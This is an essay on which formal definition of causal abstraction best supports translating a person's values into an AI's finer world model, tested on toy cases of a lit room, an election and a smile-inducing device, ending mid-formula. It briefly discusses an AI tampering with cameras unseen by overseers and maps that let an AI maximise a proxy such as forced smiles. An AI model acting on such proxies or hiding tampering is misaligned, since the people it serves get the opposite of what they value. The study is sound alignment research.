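# Choosing a definition of causal abstraction for carrying human values into an AI's world model

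## Two world models and the values to be carried between them

Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse causal model is a faithful summary of a more detailed one. Scientists often rely on such summaries. For example, an engineer reasons about the temperature and pressure of a litre of gas instead of its roughly 10^22 particles. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) mentions two more cases: psychologists explain behaviour by beliefs and desires instead of neurons, and political scientists explain elections by blocs of voters instead of individuals.

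Such summaries can fail. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and ran trials of diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that more cholesterol meant more disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, explain the conflict by noting that the total combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet's effect depends on which of the two it raises, so a model that contains only the total cannot predict what raising the total will do.

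A person's values concern things in that person's picture of the world, such as friends, trees and rooms with enough light to read in. An advanced AI may predict and plan with far finer variables, and nobody has written down human values in terms of them. If the person's picture is a faithful summary of the AI's, it might be possible to carry the values across so that the AI can act on them. But researchers have proposed several definitions of "faithful", some much stricter than others, and the choice affects what the AI ends up pursuing.

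### A causal model of a lit room

All these definitions start from the structural causal model. It consists of variables, an equation for each variable that the model explains, and background variables whose values come from outside. Rubenstein and colleagues use a room with two light bulbs and a window. B1 and B2 record whether each bulb is shining, and L records whether there is light in the room. Each takes the value 1 for yes and 0 for no. The background variables are E1, E2 and E3, and the equations are:

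B1 = E1
B2 = E2
L = B1 or B2 or E3

E3 stands for daylight from the window. A context is one setting of the background variables, such as "first bulb on, second off, no daylight". The context and the equations together determine all the other variables. The model also includes a probability for each context. Here each background variable is 1 with probability one half, independently of the others, so there are eight equally likely contexts. The room is dark in one of them, so it is lit with probability 7/8.

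An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Removing the first bulb replaces the equation B1 = E1 with B1 = 0 and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The room is then lit with probability 3/4, or 1/2 if both bulbs are removed. Intervening differs from observing, because someone who finds the room dark can infer that both bulbs are off, while someone who makes it dark without touching the bulbs learns nothing about them.

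Rubenstein and colleagues also attach to each model a list of allowed interventions. In the room, the list has four entries: do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. The list does not include forcing a bulb on, because nobody in the example can reach the switch. Beckers and Halpern describe the list as the interventions one cares about for some reason, such as being able to control them. An AI's list grows as its abilities grow.

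### Two routes from the fine model to the coarse one

Suppose the AI uses the three-variable model, which we call the fine model. We add to Rubenstein and colleagues' example a person who thinks about the room in only two variables, A (whether any lamp is on) and L (whether there is light). This person's coarse model has the equations A = F1 and L = A or F2. The background variables F1 and F2 are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 3/4 and 1/2, respectively.

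Two maps connect the models. The state map, tau, turns each state of the fine model into a state of the coarse one. Here it merges the bulbs and keeps the light: tau(b1, b2, l) = (b1 or b2, l). The intervention map, omega, turns interventions on the fine model into interventions on the coarse one. It sends "do nothing" to "do nothing" and "remove both bulbs" to "set A to 0".

The central requirement is that two routes from a fine intervention to a coarse outcome end in the same place. One route intervenes in the fine model, works out the result and translates it with tau. The other translates the intervention with omega and works out the result in the coarse model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, who apply the theory to neural networks, state the requirement for models without probabilities as a single equation. With "Solve" for the states that satisfy a model's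 equations and i for an intervention, it reads:

tau(Solve(M_fine under i)) = Solve(M_coarse under omega(i))

With probabilities, distributions over states take the place of the solutions.

The room example passes the test for both interventions that omega translates, because both routes give the same probabilities. If nobody intervenes, a lamp is on with probability 3/4 and the room is lit with probability 7/8. If someone removes both bulbs, no lamp is on and the room is lit with probability 1/2.

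Removing a single bulb matches no intervention in the coarse model. In the fine model, some lamp is then on half the time. In the coarse model, a lamp is on three quarters of the time if nobody intervenes, never if A is set to 0, and always if A is set to 1. So this coarse model is a faithful summary if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and removing both bulbs, but not if removing a single bulb is also allowed.

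The named definitions all build on this requirement, but they differ in which interventions and probabilities it must cover and what form the maps may take. Zennaro's (2022) review of the competing proposals, *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models*, separates formal properties of the map, such as whether it reaches every coarse state, from the consistency of the two routes. A definition can be stricter about one of these than the other.

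### Values defined inside the human's model

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that the AI needs a translation between the two world models. He models a human as an agent who has a causal model of the world and picks actions to maximize expected utility. Most variables in the causal model are latent, meaning the agent infers them and never observes them directly. For example, a person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from the photons that reach the eye. Human utility is a function of these latent variables.

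A person's values also depend on how the world actually is, rather than on the person's estimates of it. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds lower when mass graves appear in the news, but doesn't notice the killing in worlds where it goes unreported. The AI may then infer that people prefer genocides to go unreported. The person wanted nobody to be killed, including people they would never meet or hear of.

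The true value of a latent variable may not exist outside the model that contains it. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist. If an AI adopts the human's model, it may predict badly, but if it keeps its own, the human's utility function may have no inputs. The pointers problem is the problem of finding what the variables in a person's model correspond to in the world, or in another model of it. An August 2026 survey, *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, still lists it under the open problem of value learning.

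*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) addresses the same difficulty within a single agent. The agent has goals stated in terms of one model of the world (its "ontology"), then replaces that model with a better one in which those goals may be undefined. De Blanc composes the old utility function with a map from states of the new model to probability distributions over states of the old. To find this map, he searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other's transitions and sensor readings as closely as possible. He measures the error by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

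In de Blanc's test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that it has five. The best map found in ten runs splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares and matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is intractable for large models.

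The Alignment Research Center (ARC) approached the problem as one of oversight. Its *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans involve tampering with the cameras, and the prediction model may represent the tampering even though nothing on screen reveals it. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

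### The pulled-back utility

Suppose for a moment that someone hands over the state map. Carrying the values across is then a matter of composing two functions:

U_fine(v) = U_human(tau(v))

The pulled-back utility of a fine state v is the person's own utility function applied to the translation of v into the person's terms. Suppose the person in the lit room values light at 1 and running lamps at −0.2, so that U_human(A, L) = L − 0.2A. The fine model then gives the following results.

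| Action | Chance that a lamp is on | Chance that the room is lit | Expected pulled-back utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.725 |
| Remove one bulb | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.65 |
| Remove both bulbs | 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use a construction with the same structure. They represent a person's ontology as a function from a whole course of events to a list of feature strengths. The value of the events is the sum of those strengths, each weighted by how much the person likes the feature. A separate function gives the strengths the person believes are present after seeing only some of what happened, and these can differ from the actual strengths. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes believed a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of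 the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The state map therefore has to track the features that are really there, because pulling utility back through a person's beliefs would reproduce the mistake about the mass graves.

The formula for U_fine contains no causal terms. The AI predicts with the fine model, translates the predicted states and compares their scores. This works even for removing one bulb, which matches no intervention on the coarse model. It also works for a patient who cares only about heart disease, with a state map that adds LDL to HDL and copies the disease variable unchanged. An AI with the correct fine model ranks every diet correctly by pulled-back utility, even though the patient's own model, in which total cholesterol causes disease, is useless for choosing a diet. Once tau is given, the requirement that the two routes agree does not affect the ranking, but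 it has two other uses, which are easy to confuse.

#### Choosing the map

In practice someone has to find tau, and most candidates are absurd. A map that sends every fine state to the person's favourite coarse state would make the AI indifferent between all actions. Agreement rules this map out. The person's favourite state is a lit room with no lamp on, so under this map no lamp would ever be on, whereas in the coarse model a lamp is on three quarters of the time. Rubenstein and colleagues note that fixing any two of the fine model, the state map and the coarse model constrains the third, so when both models are known, agreement constrains the map. De Blanc's search similarly picks the map that makes predictions come out the same after translation.

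How tightly it constrains the map depends on which interventions and probabilities it covers. An inverted map for the lit room agrees with tau whenever a lamp is on, but when both lamps are off it translates a dark room as lit and a lit room as dark. If nobody intervenes, "lamps off and dark" and "lamps off and lit" each have probability 1/8, so swapping them changes no probability. With both bulbs removed, each has probability 1/2, and the swap again changes nothing. The inverted map therefore passes for both allowed interventions and gives each the same expected utility as the correct map.

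If the AI gains a way to force the room dark, its best plan under the inverted map is to remove both bulbs and black out the room. This plan scores 1, the highest possible value, but the person would score the result at 0. If the list of allowed interventions had included forcing the room dark, agreement would have excluded the inverted map, because under that intervention the map translates the room as lit a quarter of the time, and no intervention on the coarse model produces that.

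Requiring agreement also carries the opposite risk, because it compares the AI's model with the person's, and the person may be wrong about causes. This follows from the cholesterol case, though the papers do not make the point. The patient's state map is correct but fails the requirement, because total cholesterol does not have the effect that the patient's model gives it. A search that required agreement would reject this map and might select one that redefines "disease" to make the patient's theory true. Using agreement to choose the map makes sense only to the extent that the person's causal beliefs are worth keeping.

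Conditions other than causal agreement can also narrow the choice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations, each of whom explains the links between those observations by a latent variable. They show that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever the second agent's variable is, exactly when the first agent's variable satisfies two conditions: the observations are independent of one another given the variable, and each observation alone is enough to recover it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both, since it can be recovered from any chunk of the gas and distant chunks have nothing else in common.

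A translation is guaranteed to exist for such variables, and the theorem does not use interventions. It is less clear how far the theorem applies to human values. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, observes that work on natural latents repeatedly uses gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discusses friendship, loyalty or goodness.

#### Planning in the human's model

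If the two routes agree, Rubenstein and colleagues point out, anyone who wants to reason about the coarse variables can do so in the coarse model alone. The consequence for values takes one more step, which is an inference from their definition. Write E for expected value, v for fine states and w for coarse states. For each allowed intervention i,

E_fine[U_human(tau(v)) under i] = E_coarse[U_human(w) under omega(i)]

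The left side averages human utility over translated fine states. Agreement means those translated states have the same distribution as the coarse states on the right, so the averages are equal. A person can then evaluate a plan in their own terms and get the same number as the AI's detailed calculation would give. This matters for oversight, and for any AI that saves computation by planning with coarse concepts.

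Where the two models disagree, using one in place of the other is no longer justified. Someone who has to judge "remove one bulb" in the two-variable model must treat it as either "leave the lamps alone", with a value of 0.725, or "put the lamps out", with a value of 0.5. Its actual value is 0.65, so treating it as "leave the lamps alone" would wrongly rank it above a plan with a value of 0.7.

In practice, the requirement can therefore matter for one use and not the other. An AI that plans in its own fine model, with a state map that people have independent reasons to trust, is no worse off when agreement breaks down over a single bulb, but a person who checks its plans in the coarse model can be badly misled. If the AI's designers found the state map by searching for agreement, the AI depends on the requirement even if it never plans in human terms.

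### Six tests for a definition

These cases suggest six tests for any definition of a faithful summary when the coarse model is a human's and the fine one is an AI's. A weak definition will fail some of these tests, while a very strict one may pass them all but be of little use because no realistic pair of models satisfies it.

1. It ranks actions correctly. For the actions open to the AI, the order by expected utility in the coarse model should match the order by expected pulled-back utility in the fine one. Equal numbers are sufficient for this but more than it needs.

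2. It does not hold by coincidence. The inverted map gets through only because daylight is a fair coin toss. If both models put the chance of daylight at seven in ten, the swap would show up in the probabilities. Beckers and Halpern construct an extreme case in which two unrelated models each count as a summary of the other, because a single context has all the probability and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing.

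3. It holds in new situations. An AI that changes the world a great deal will meet contexts that were rare or absent when people checked the map. Agreement averaged over the old contexts gives no assurance about them.

4. It shows where translation fails. A state map that covers every fine state always returns an answer, even about the happiness of ghosts. It would be better for the map to be undefined at such points, or for agreement to break visibly, as it does over the single bulb. Geiger and colleagues allow both the state map and the intervention map to be partial, which leaves room for this.

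5. It preserves judgments about what would have happened. People care about harm, and to call something a harm is often to compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Take an occasion when a lamp is on and there is daylight. Had both bulbs been missing, the room would still have been lit. Under the inverted map the answer is that it would have been dark, although every probability agrees. Rubenstein and colleagues leave such counterfactual reasoning to future work.

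6. It survives revision of the AI's model. De Blanc imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, and that then adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an online reference article, asks how to specify a goal about diamonds when nobody may know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, or where to find diamonds in the AI's model. A map that passes with today's fine model should be of some help in finding one for its successor.

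## Exact transformations: agreement under one distribution

Rubenstein and colleagues gave one of the earliest formal definitions of a faithful summary, which they called an exact transformation. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) and *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) both build on this definition. There are several competing definitions, and Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, see no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

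### The definition

An exact transformation relates two causal models, each with its own list of allowed interventions and its own probability distribution over contexts. Write P_i for the distribution over fine states under a fine intervention i, and Q_j for the distribution over coarse states under a coarse intervention j. The state map tau turns P_i into a distribution over coarse states, the "pushforward" of P_i. It gives each coarse state w the total probability of the fine states that translate to w:

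tau(P_i)(w) = sum of P_i(v) over all fine states v with tau(v) = w

If nobody intervenes in the lit room, three fine states translate to the coarse state "lamp on, room lit": only the first bulb is on, only the second is on, or both are on. Each fine state has probability 1/4, so the pushforward gives the coarse state probability 3/4.

The coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if some order-preserving intervention map omega, from the fine list onto the whole of the coarse list, satisfies

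tau(P_i) = Q_omega(i) for every allowed fine intervention i

Because omega covers the whole coarse list, every coarse intervention has at least one implementation. Without this condition, a person could choose a plan in their own terms that the AI could not carry out.

In this order, one intervention comes before another if the second makes all the same settings and possibly more, so "remove the first bulb" comes before "remove both bulbs". Rubenstein and colleagues regard the requirement that omega preserve this order as one of their core ideas, and give two examples of what goes wrong without it. In the first, a fine model has two quantities that always cancel when nobody intervenes, and the coarse model replaces them with their sum. Omega could then translate "do nothing" as "set the sum to zero". All the probabilities would match, but the coarse model would describe an untouched system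 as one that somebody had intervened on.

In the second example, "do nothing" translates correctly, but an action becomes "set the sum to 1" and an extended version of it becomes "set the sum to 0". Someone can perform the first action in the fine model and then add to it, but the two translated actions contradict each other in the coarse model.

### An election with 99 voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with a vote on a proposition. The campaign in favour can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has 102 variables: one for each of the 99 votes, one for each advertisement, and one for the total number of votes in favour. Background variables determine which advertisements run and how each voter responds to them.

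The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters or young single people. Members of a group have the same probability of voting in favour, given the advertisements. The coarse model's six variables are the number of votes in favour from each group, the two advertisements, and which side won. The state map adds the votes in each group and compares the overall total with the number needed to win. The allowed interventions set the advertisements, and omega leaves these interventions unchanged. For any distribution over the fine contexts, there is a distribution over the coarse contexts that makes the two routes agree.

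Beckers and Halpern stress that the list must leave out interventions on single voters, because it is unclear what "make voter 3 vote in favour" would become in the coarse model. With that vote fixed, the first group's total can be anything from 1 to 33. No intervention on the coarse model gives the right distribution, because it either fixes the total at one number or leaves it to its usual causes, in which case the total can also be 0. A campaign that only buys advertising can ignore this problem, but it matters for an AI that can talk to voters one at a time. If the AI's designers leave these conversations off the list, the definition places no condition on them. If the designers include the conversations, this coarse model is no longer an exact transformation.

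### Expected utility on both sides

The definition makes the two distributions over coarse states identical, so every allowed action's expected utility in the person's model equals its expected pulled-back utility in the AI's. The ingredients are standard. *Subjective Causality* (2024) also ranks actions by expected utility, using a causal model, a probability for each context and a utility for each complete state. A person who cares about the worst case or the chance of a disaster, rather than the average, also gets the same answer from either model.

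In the election, someone who cares about the result and the group totals can therefore evaluate an advertisement by considering at most 34 × 34 × 34 = 39,304 combinations of totals, instead of the fine model's 2^99 voting patterns. In *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025) make a similar saving with two models that agree only approximately. Their learner chooses which community to lock down in a simulated epidemic. It first tries the options in a coarse simulator that takes little compute, discards those that do clearly worse than the best, and then tests the rest in a detailed simulator that takes much more. When it discarded options strictly enough, it lost less reward overall than a learner that used only the detailed simulator.

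So an exact transformation passes the test of ranking actions correctly, provided that the actions are on the list and the state map is right. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) shows why the state map matters. It uses a closely related definition to study an agent that repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. It bounds the difference in expected reward between an action and its translation by the sum of the disagreement between the two routes and the distortion of the reward by the state map. It also proves that even if the routes agree exactly, the best action in the fine model may not translate to the best action in the coarse one.

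In one of their two counterexamples, the models assign different utilities to the same outcomes. Pulled-back utility avoids this because the fine model has no utility of its own. The other counterexample is a more serious problem for values. It involves a treatment and an outcome whose relationship stays the same when the labels of both are swapped. Suppose 80% of treated patients recover and 20% of untreated ones do. A swapped map translates "untreated" as "treated" and "still ill" as "recovered". Withholding the treatment leaves 80% of patients ill, which the map translates as treating them and curing 80%. The two routes agree, and an AI that maximizes pulled-back utility withholds the treatment.

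Stricter definitions of abstraction still allow this map if the outcome matches the treatment in all but a random fifth of patients, because changing both labels leaves that rule the same. Zennaro and colleagues think such symmetry is unlikely in real cases, and suggest requiring the map to keep better outcomes ranked above worse ones. That works for their agent, whose rewards are already numbers. For human values, the requirement assumes that someone already knows which fine-grained states are better, but the map was supposed to supply that knowledge.

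### Adding one intervention to another

Rubenstein and colleagues also prove a result they call causal consistency. It concerns two allowed interventions, i and j, where j makes all the settings that i makes and adds some more. Starting from the fine model under i, one can make the additional settings and then translate the resulting distribution, or translate first and then make the corresponding additions in the coarse model. Both routes lead to the same distribution over coarse states. The equality in the definition ensures that each distribution translates correctly, and the preservation of order ensures that the corresponding additions can be made in the coarse model.

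In the election, i might be "run the first advertisement" and j "run both". A person who has approved the first can consider the second as an addition to it, using only groups and winners. Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that the coarse variables then count as causes in their own right, and that claims such as "raising temperature increases pressure" are meaningful only under this condition.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to fixed values. It does not cover plans like "Run the second advertisement only if the polls are bad," which make the advertisement depend on the polls. Most of a capable AI's plans would contain such conditions.

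### Unrelated models that pass

The definition is also too easy to satisfy. Beckers and Halpern give a case in which two unrelated models summarize each other. The models can be about anything, so we can use the two-variable model of the lit room and the fine model of the election. The only allowed intervention in each is "do nothing". In the room model, all the probability is on a single context, in which a lamp is on and there is no daylight. In the election model, it is all on a context in which the proposition loses by 40 votes to 59.

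If the state map sends every possible state of the election to "lamp on, room lit", the translated election and the room are both in that state with certainty, so the room is an exact transformation of the election. A map that sends every state of the room to the actual election result likewise makes the election an exact transformation of the room. If the person values light at 1 and running lamps at −0.2, the first map gives every election result a pulled-back utility of 0.8.

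Beckers and Halpern trace the problem to states that never occur. The coarse model can behave in any way in contexts that don't affect the probabilities under the allowed interventions. If few interventions are allowed or few contexts have positive probability, almost nothing constrains the coarse model.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example in which spreading the probability over many contexts does not solve the problem. The fine model has three yes-or-no variables: earthquake, smoke and alarm. Earthquake and smoke are independent coin tosses. The alarm responds to either, but a third coin toss reverses its response half the time, so each of the eight fine states has probability 1/8. The coarse model has two variables, disaster (earthquake or smoke) and alarm.

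If "do nothing" is the only allowed intervention, the state map can shuffle equally probable states freely. One of Xia and Bareinboim's maps translates smoke as "alarm". Another follows no pattern and translates only two fine-grained states as "no disaster": one with an earthquake, smoke and a ringing alarm, and one with an earthquake alone. If a person wants to avoid disasters, an AI with this map would prefer states with an earthquake.

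The definition does little to narrow the choice of map here. To match the coarse probabilities, a map must send three fine states to each of the two coarse states with a disaster and one to each of the two without. There are 1,120 such maps, and only 40 of them send the right two fine states to the coarse states without a disaster. An exact transformation therefore fails the test that it should not hold by coincidence. Longer lists of interventions help. If the list also includes lighting a fire, the patternless map fails, because it then translates a quarter of the cases as "no disaster, alarm silent" and half as "disaster, alarm ringing", and no intervention on the coarse model produces those probabilities.

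A longer list does not remove every coincidence. Xia and Bareinboim also describe a coarse model in which disasters have no effect on the alarm. This model passes with the correct state map and a list that includes causing earthquakes, fires and alarms, because the alarm rings half the time whatever happens. The error is harmless for choosing among the listed actions, since all the probabilities are right. But the model is wrong about whether the alarm would have rung without the fire, so the definition fails the test about what would have happened.

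### Ghosts and daylight

An exact transformation is also bad at showing where translation fails. The definition lets a person's model contain states that nothing in the AI's model maps to, but only if the person's model gives those states zero probability under every allowed intervention. Suppose a person thinks there is a 30% chance that happy ghosts exist. The equality requires the state map tau to send fine states with a total probability of 30% to "happy ghosts exist". A detailed model has so many states that, if the list of allowed interventions is short, a search will probably find some set with the right total under each of them. The AI would then treat that set as the ghosts' happiness and try to bring it about.

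The definition helps somewhat when the AI's model is revised, because exact transformations compose. If the person's model is an exact transformation of the old fine model, and the old fine model is an exact transformation of the new one, then the person's model is also an exact transformation of the new one.

The test of new situations is harder to pass, because the definition fixes one distribution over contexts. An AI can run into trouble here just by observing the world, without changing it. The inverted map of the lit room, which swaps "lit" and "dark" whenever both lamps are off, satisfies the definition as long as the allowed interventions are doing nothing and removing both bulbs. Suppose the AI now looks out of the window before choosing between them.

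| Plan | Score under the correct map | Score under the inverted map |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Remove both bulbs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove both bulbs only if there is daylight | 0.8 | 0.425 |
| Remove both bulbs only if there is no daylight | 0.425 | 0.8 |

The maps agree on both fixed actions but disagree completely on the conditional plans. The sensible plan is to save the lamps on bright days. With the inverted map, the AI removes the bulbs exactly when the person needs them, even though it takes only actions on the list. The definition allows this because it compares only probabilities added up over all contexts, so it does not require a bright day in the AI's model to correspond to a bright day in the person's.

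## Uniform transformations and situations the AI makes new

An exact transformation guarantees that the fine and coarse models agree under only one distribution over contexts, and an AI that changes the world may change that distribution. Beckers and Halpern define a stronger relation, in which a coarse model is a uniform transformation of a fine one if, for every distribution over the fine model's contexts, some distribution over the coarse model's contexts makes the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one. The state map tau and the intervention map omega must be the same for every distribution.

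### Agreement in each context

Nobody could check every distribution one by one, but Beckers and Halpern prove in their Theorem 3.8 that nobody has to. The definition holds exactly when there is a context map c, which assigns a coarse context to each fine one, such that for every fine context u and every allowed intervention i

tau(M_fine(u, i)) = M_coarse(c(u), omega(i))

Here M(u, i) is the state that a model's equations give in context u under intervention i. The condition contains no probabilities.

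For one half of the proof, we start with a context map c. Given any distribution over fine contexts, we move the probability of each context u to c(u). The two routes agree in every context, so they also agree in distribution.

The other half puts all the probability on a single fine context u. Under each intervention, the fine model then gives one state with certainty, so the coarse contexts that give the translation of that state must have a total probability of 1. If the list of interventions is countable, the coarse contexts that give the right translation under all of them also have a total probability of 1. So at least one such context exists, and c(u) can be any of them.

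That last step can fail if the list is uncountable. Suppose a bell in the fine model rings at every setting of a continuous dial, while the bell in the coarse model fails at one random setting, determined by the context. The coarse bell rings at any given setting with probability 1, so the models' probabilities agree, but in every coarse context the models disagree at one setting.

The theorem fixes the calculation that went wrong for conditional plans. If an AI chooses among allowed interventions according to the context, its plan has the same expected utility in both models, as long as the person's model uses the probabilities that c supplies. This is an inference from the theorem. The condition on probabilities matters because the theorem requires only that some context map exist, and even the inverted map of the lit room has one. That context map sends every day with daylight to a day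 without it, and vice versa. On a bright day with the bulbs removed, the AI's room is lit and the inverted map translates it as dark. The person's model also gives a dark room, because its context has no daylight.

Even a map that translates every state as the person's favourite, "room lit, no lamp on", counts as a uniform transformation. Its context map sends every context to the one with daylight and no lamp, where removing the bulbs changes nothing. Requiring agreement under the person's own probabilities ruled this map out, but a uniform transformation can use whatever coarse probabilities make the models match. Beckers and Halpern write that uniformity excludes their example of two unrelated models, but their own theorem shows that it doesn't, because a map that sends every state to one state needs only a context map that sends every context to one context.

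Anyone who uses uniformity to choose a state map should therefore add two checks. The context map should turn the AI's probabilities into the person's, which excludes the favourite-state map. People should also check where the context map sends contexts they recognize, such as sunny days, which excludes the inverted map.

### A device that makes people smile

The following example, which is not from the papers, shows what uniformity adds. In the AI's model, H records whether a person is happy, W whether they wear a device that pulls the face into a smile, S whether they are smiling, and R whether they return a greeting. Background variables determine H and W, and the other equations are:

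S = H or W
R = H

The person's model has two variables, G (happy) and R' (returns a greeting), with the equation R' = G. The allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting H, which omega maps to setting G. There are two candidate state maps: the happiness map, which computes G from H, and the smile map, which computes G from S. Both compute R' from R.

Until someone builds the device, people smile exactly when they are happy. If 60% of people are happy, both maps give "happy, returns greetings" with probability 0.6 and "unhappy, does not" with probability 0.4. Both maps are exact, and they give every allowed action the same expected utility. They also agree about conditional plans, so no amount of data from a world without the device can tell them apart.

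Now put all the probability on the context of an unhappy person who wears the device.

| Intervention | H | W | S | R | Happiness map (G, R') | Smile map (G, R') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Set H to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Set H to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the person's model, happy people always return greetings, so no context produces (1, 0) under any of these interventions. The smile map fails the uniformity requirement, and the happiness map meets it. If the person values happiness at 1, an AI using the smile map would expect fitting everyone with the device to score 1, when the correct score is still 0.6.

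Learned reward models make a similar mistake. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tested models that predict which robot behaviour people prefer. With raw images as input, the existing methods attended too much to a cube's colour, and their accuracy fell on test cases outside the training distribution. The paper's own method, which also learns from people's stated reasons for their preferences, kept an accuracy of 0.793 and 0.900 on two pushing tasks with distracting background colours.

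The rejection of the smile map depends on the device being a poor fake. If a better device also made its wearers return greetings, the smile map would give (1, 1) when nobody intervenes, which the person's model allows. Only "set H to 0" would still rule it out, because a wearer whom the AI makes unhappy keeps smiling. The smile map would therefore pass if the list of interventions left out making people unhappy, and designers may see little reason to include that.

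### New contexts and new actions

Uniformity covers every context that the AI's model can represent, however rare, but it covers only the actions on the list. Switching on the smile device was not on the list, but the omission did no harm because some contexts already contain the device and have the same consequences.

Other actions have no such stand-in. R equals H in every context and under every allowed intervention, so a third map, which reads both G and R' from R, also passes. If the AI later learns to pay unhappy people to return greetings, this map translates them as happy. Adding the combined action "set H to 0 and R to 1" to the AI's list excludes the map. This action extends "set H to 0", so its translation would have to extend "set G to 0", but the map translates the result as a happy person. Adding "set R" alone does not exclude the map, because omega may translate it as "set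 G".

A longer list of allowed interventions can also exclude useful coarse models. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its speed, height and mass in the fine model and by its kinetic and potential energy in the coarse one. The coarse model works until the list includes changing the mass alone, which matches no intervention on the two energies.

The modeller partly decides what counts as a new context and what counts as a new action. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents changes in the environment as interventions on the causal model, and its planner keeps a joint belief about the current state and the environment. A modeller can also do the reverse and represent an action as a context. For example, a background variable P could record whether somebody is paying for greetings, with the equation R = H or P. Doing this for every variable that the AI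 might tamper with would extend uniformity to new actions, but the person's model would then need a matching context for each kind of tampering.

### When the person's equations are false

The person's model in the example has no context that matches paid greetings. An unhappy person who returns a greeting for money should translate as (0, 1), but the model cannot produce that state because it has R' = G. The correct map therefore fails uniformity for the same reason the smile map did.

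If the lists also include setting R, translated as setting R', no state map passes. Suppose somebody is paying an unhappy person. Neither setting H to 0 nor setting R to 1 changes anything, so both interventions lead to the same fine state, which tau can translate in only one way. No single translation satisfies both interventions, because in the person's model the greeting is not returned when G is set to 0 but is returned when R' is set to 1.

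This problem would not stop a transformation from being exact if paid greetings had probability zero, but uniformity gives the rarest context as much weight as the most common. People form most of their causal beliefs in familiar conditions, and a capable AI's model will represent many conditions that nobody has experienced. For a person's equations to hold in all of them, the person would need a correct theory of things they have never thought about. If no map is uniform, the AI's designers cannot use this definition to carry the person's values into its model.

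One remedy is a more modest model of the person's beliefs. Most people would say that happy people return greetings, other things being equal. Suppose the person's model includes a background variable for the exceptions, which determines whether someone returns greetings always, never, only when happy or only when unhappy. Paid greetings then correspond to "always", and the correct map passes. The smile map still fails. An unhappy wearer of the original device does not return a greeting, but returns it once the AI makes them happy. The smile map translates them as happy both times, and no single context of the person's model allows a happy person both to return greetings and not to return them. The drawback of this remedy is that the person's model no longer predicts much by itself, so to judge a plan, the person must rely on the AI to say how common each kind of exception is.

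*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) offers a more drastic remedy, which keeps the state map and replaces the coarse model's equations. Its algorithm takes a fine model and a state map that computes each coarse variable from its own fine variables, and builds a coarse model that agrees with the fine one on every question about the coarse variables, including counterfactual ones. The paper also allows a coarse model to count as an abstraction for one question and not for another. Under this approach, a person would keep their concepts and give up their mistaken beliefs about causes. But agreement between the models could no longer help anyone choose the state map, because the algorithm would build a matching model for the smile map too.

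### A limited set of distributions

*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* requires agreement across a limited set of plausible distributions for each model, rather than for just one distribution or for all of them. Its formal definition requires every fine distribution in one set to match every coarse distribution in the other, whereas a uniform transformation lets the coarse distribution depend on the fine one. Taken literally, the formal definition is very strict. If 60% of people are happy under one fine distribution and 50% under another, no coarse distribution can match both, so even the happiness map fails. In practice, the paper's method searches for the map with the smallest worst-case mismatch.

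The set contains all distributions within a chosen radius of the one observed in the data. The paper measures distance by how far probability has to move, as a root mean square, to turn one distribution into the other (the 2-Wasserstein distance). The method has three steps:

1. Subtract each equation's predictions from the data, which leaves the values of the background variables.
2. Shift those values, within a budget that the radius sets, so as to make the mismatch between the two routes as large as possible.
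3. Adjust the state map, which is a matrix, to reduce that mismatch, then return to step 2.

The mismatch is an average over the allowed interventions, so a bad error on one action can hide among small errors on the others.

The paper proves two guarantees. The first says how large the radius must be for the set to contain the true distribution with a chosen probability. For models with more than two variables, this radius shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of variables in the larger model. With six variables, halving the radius takes 64 times as much data. The second guarantee limits the worst mismatch for a state map T. It is at most the average, over interventions i, of

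(r_coarse + m_i + r_fine × ‖T‖)²

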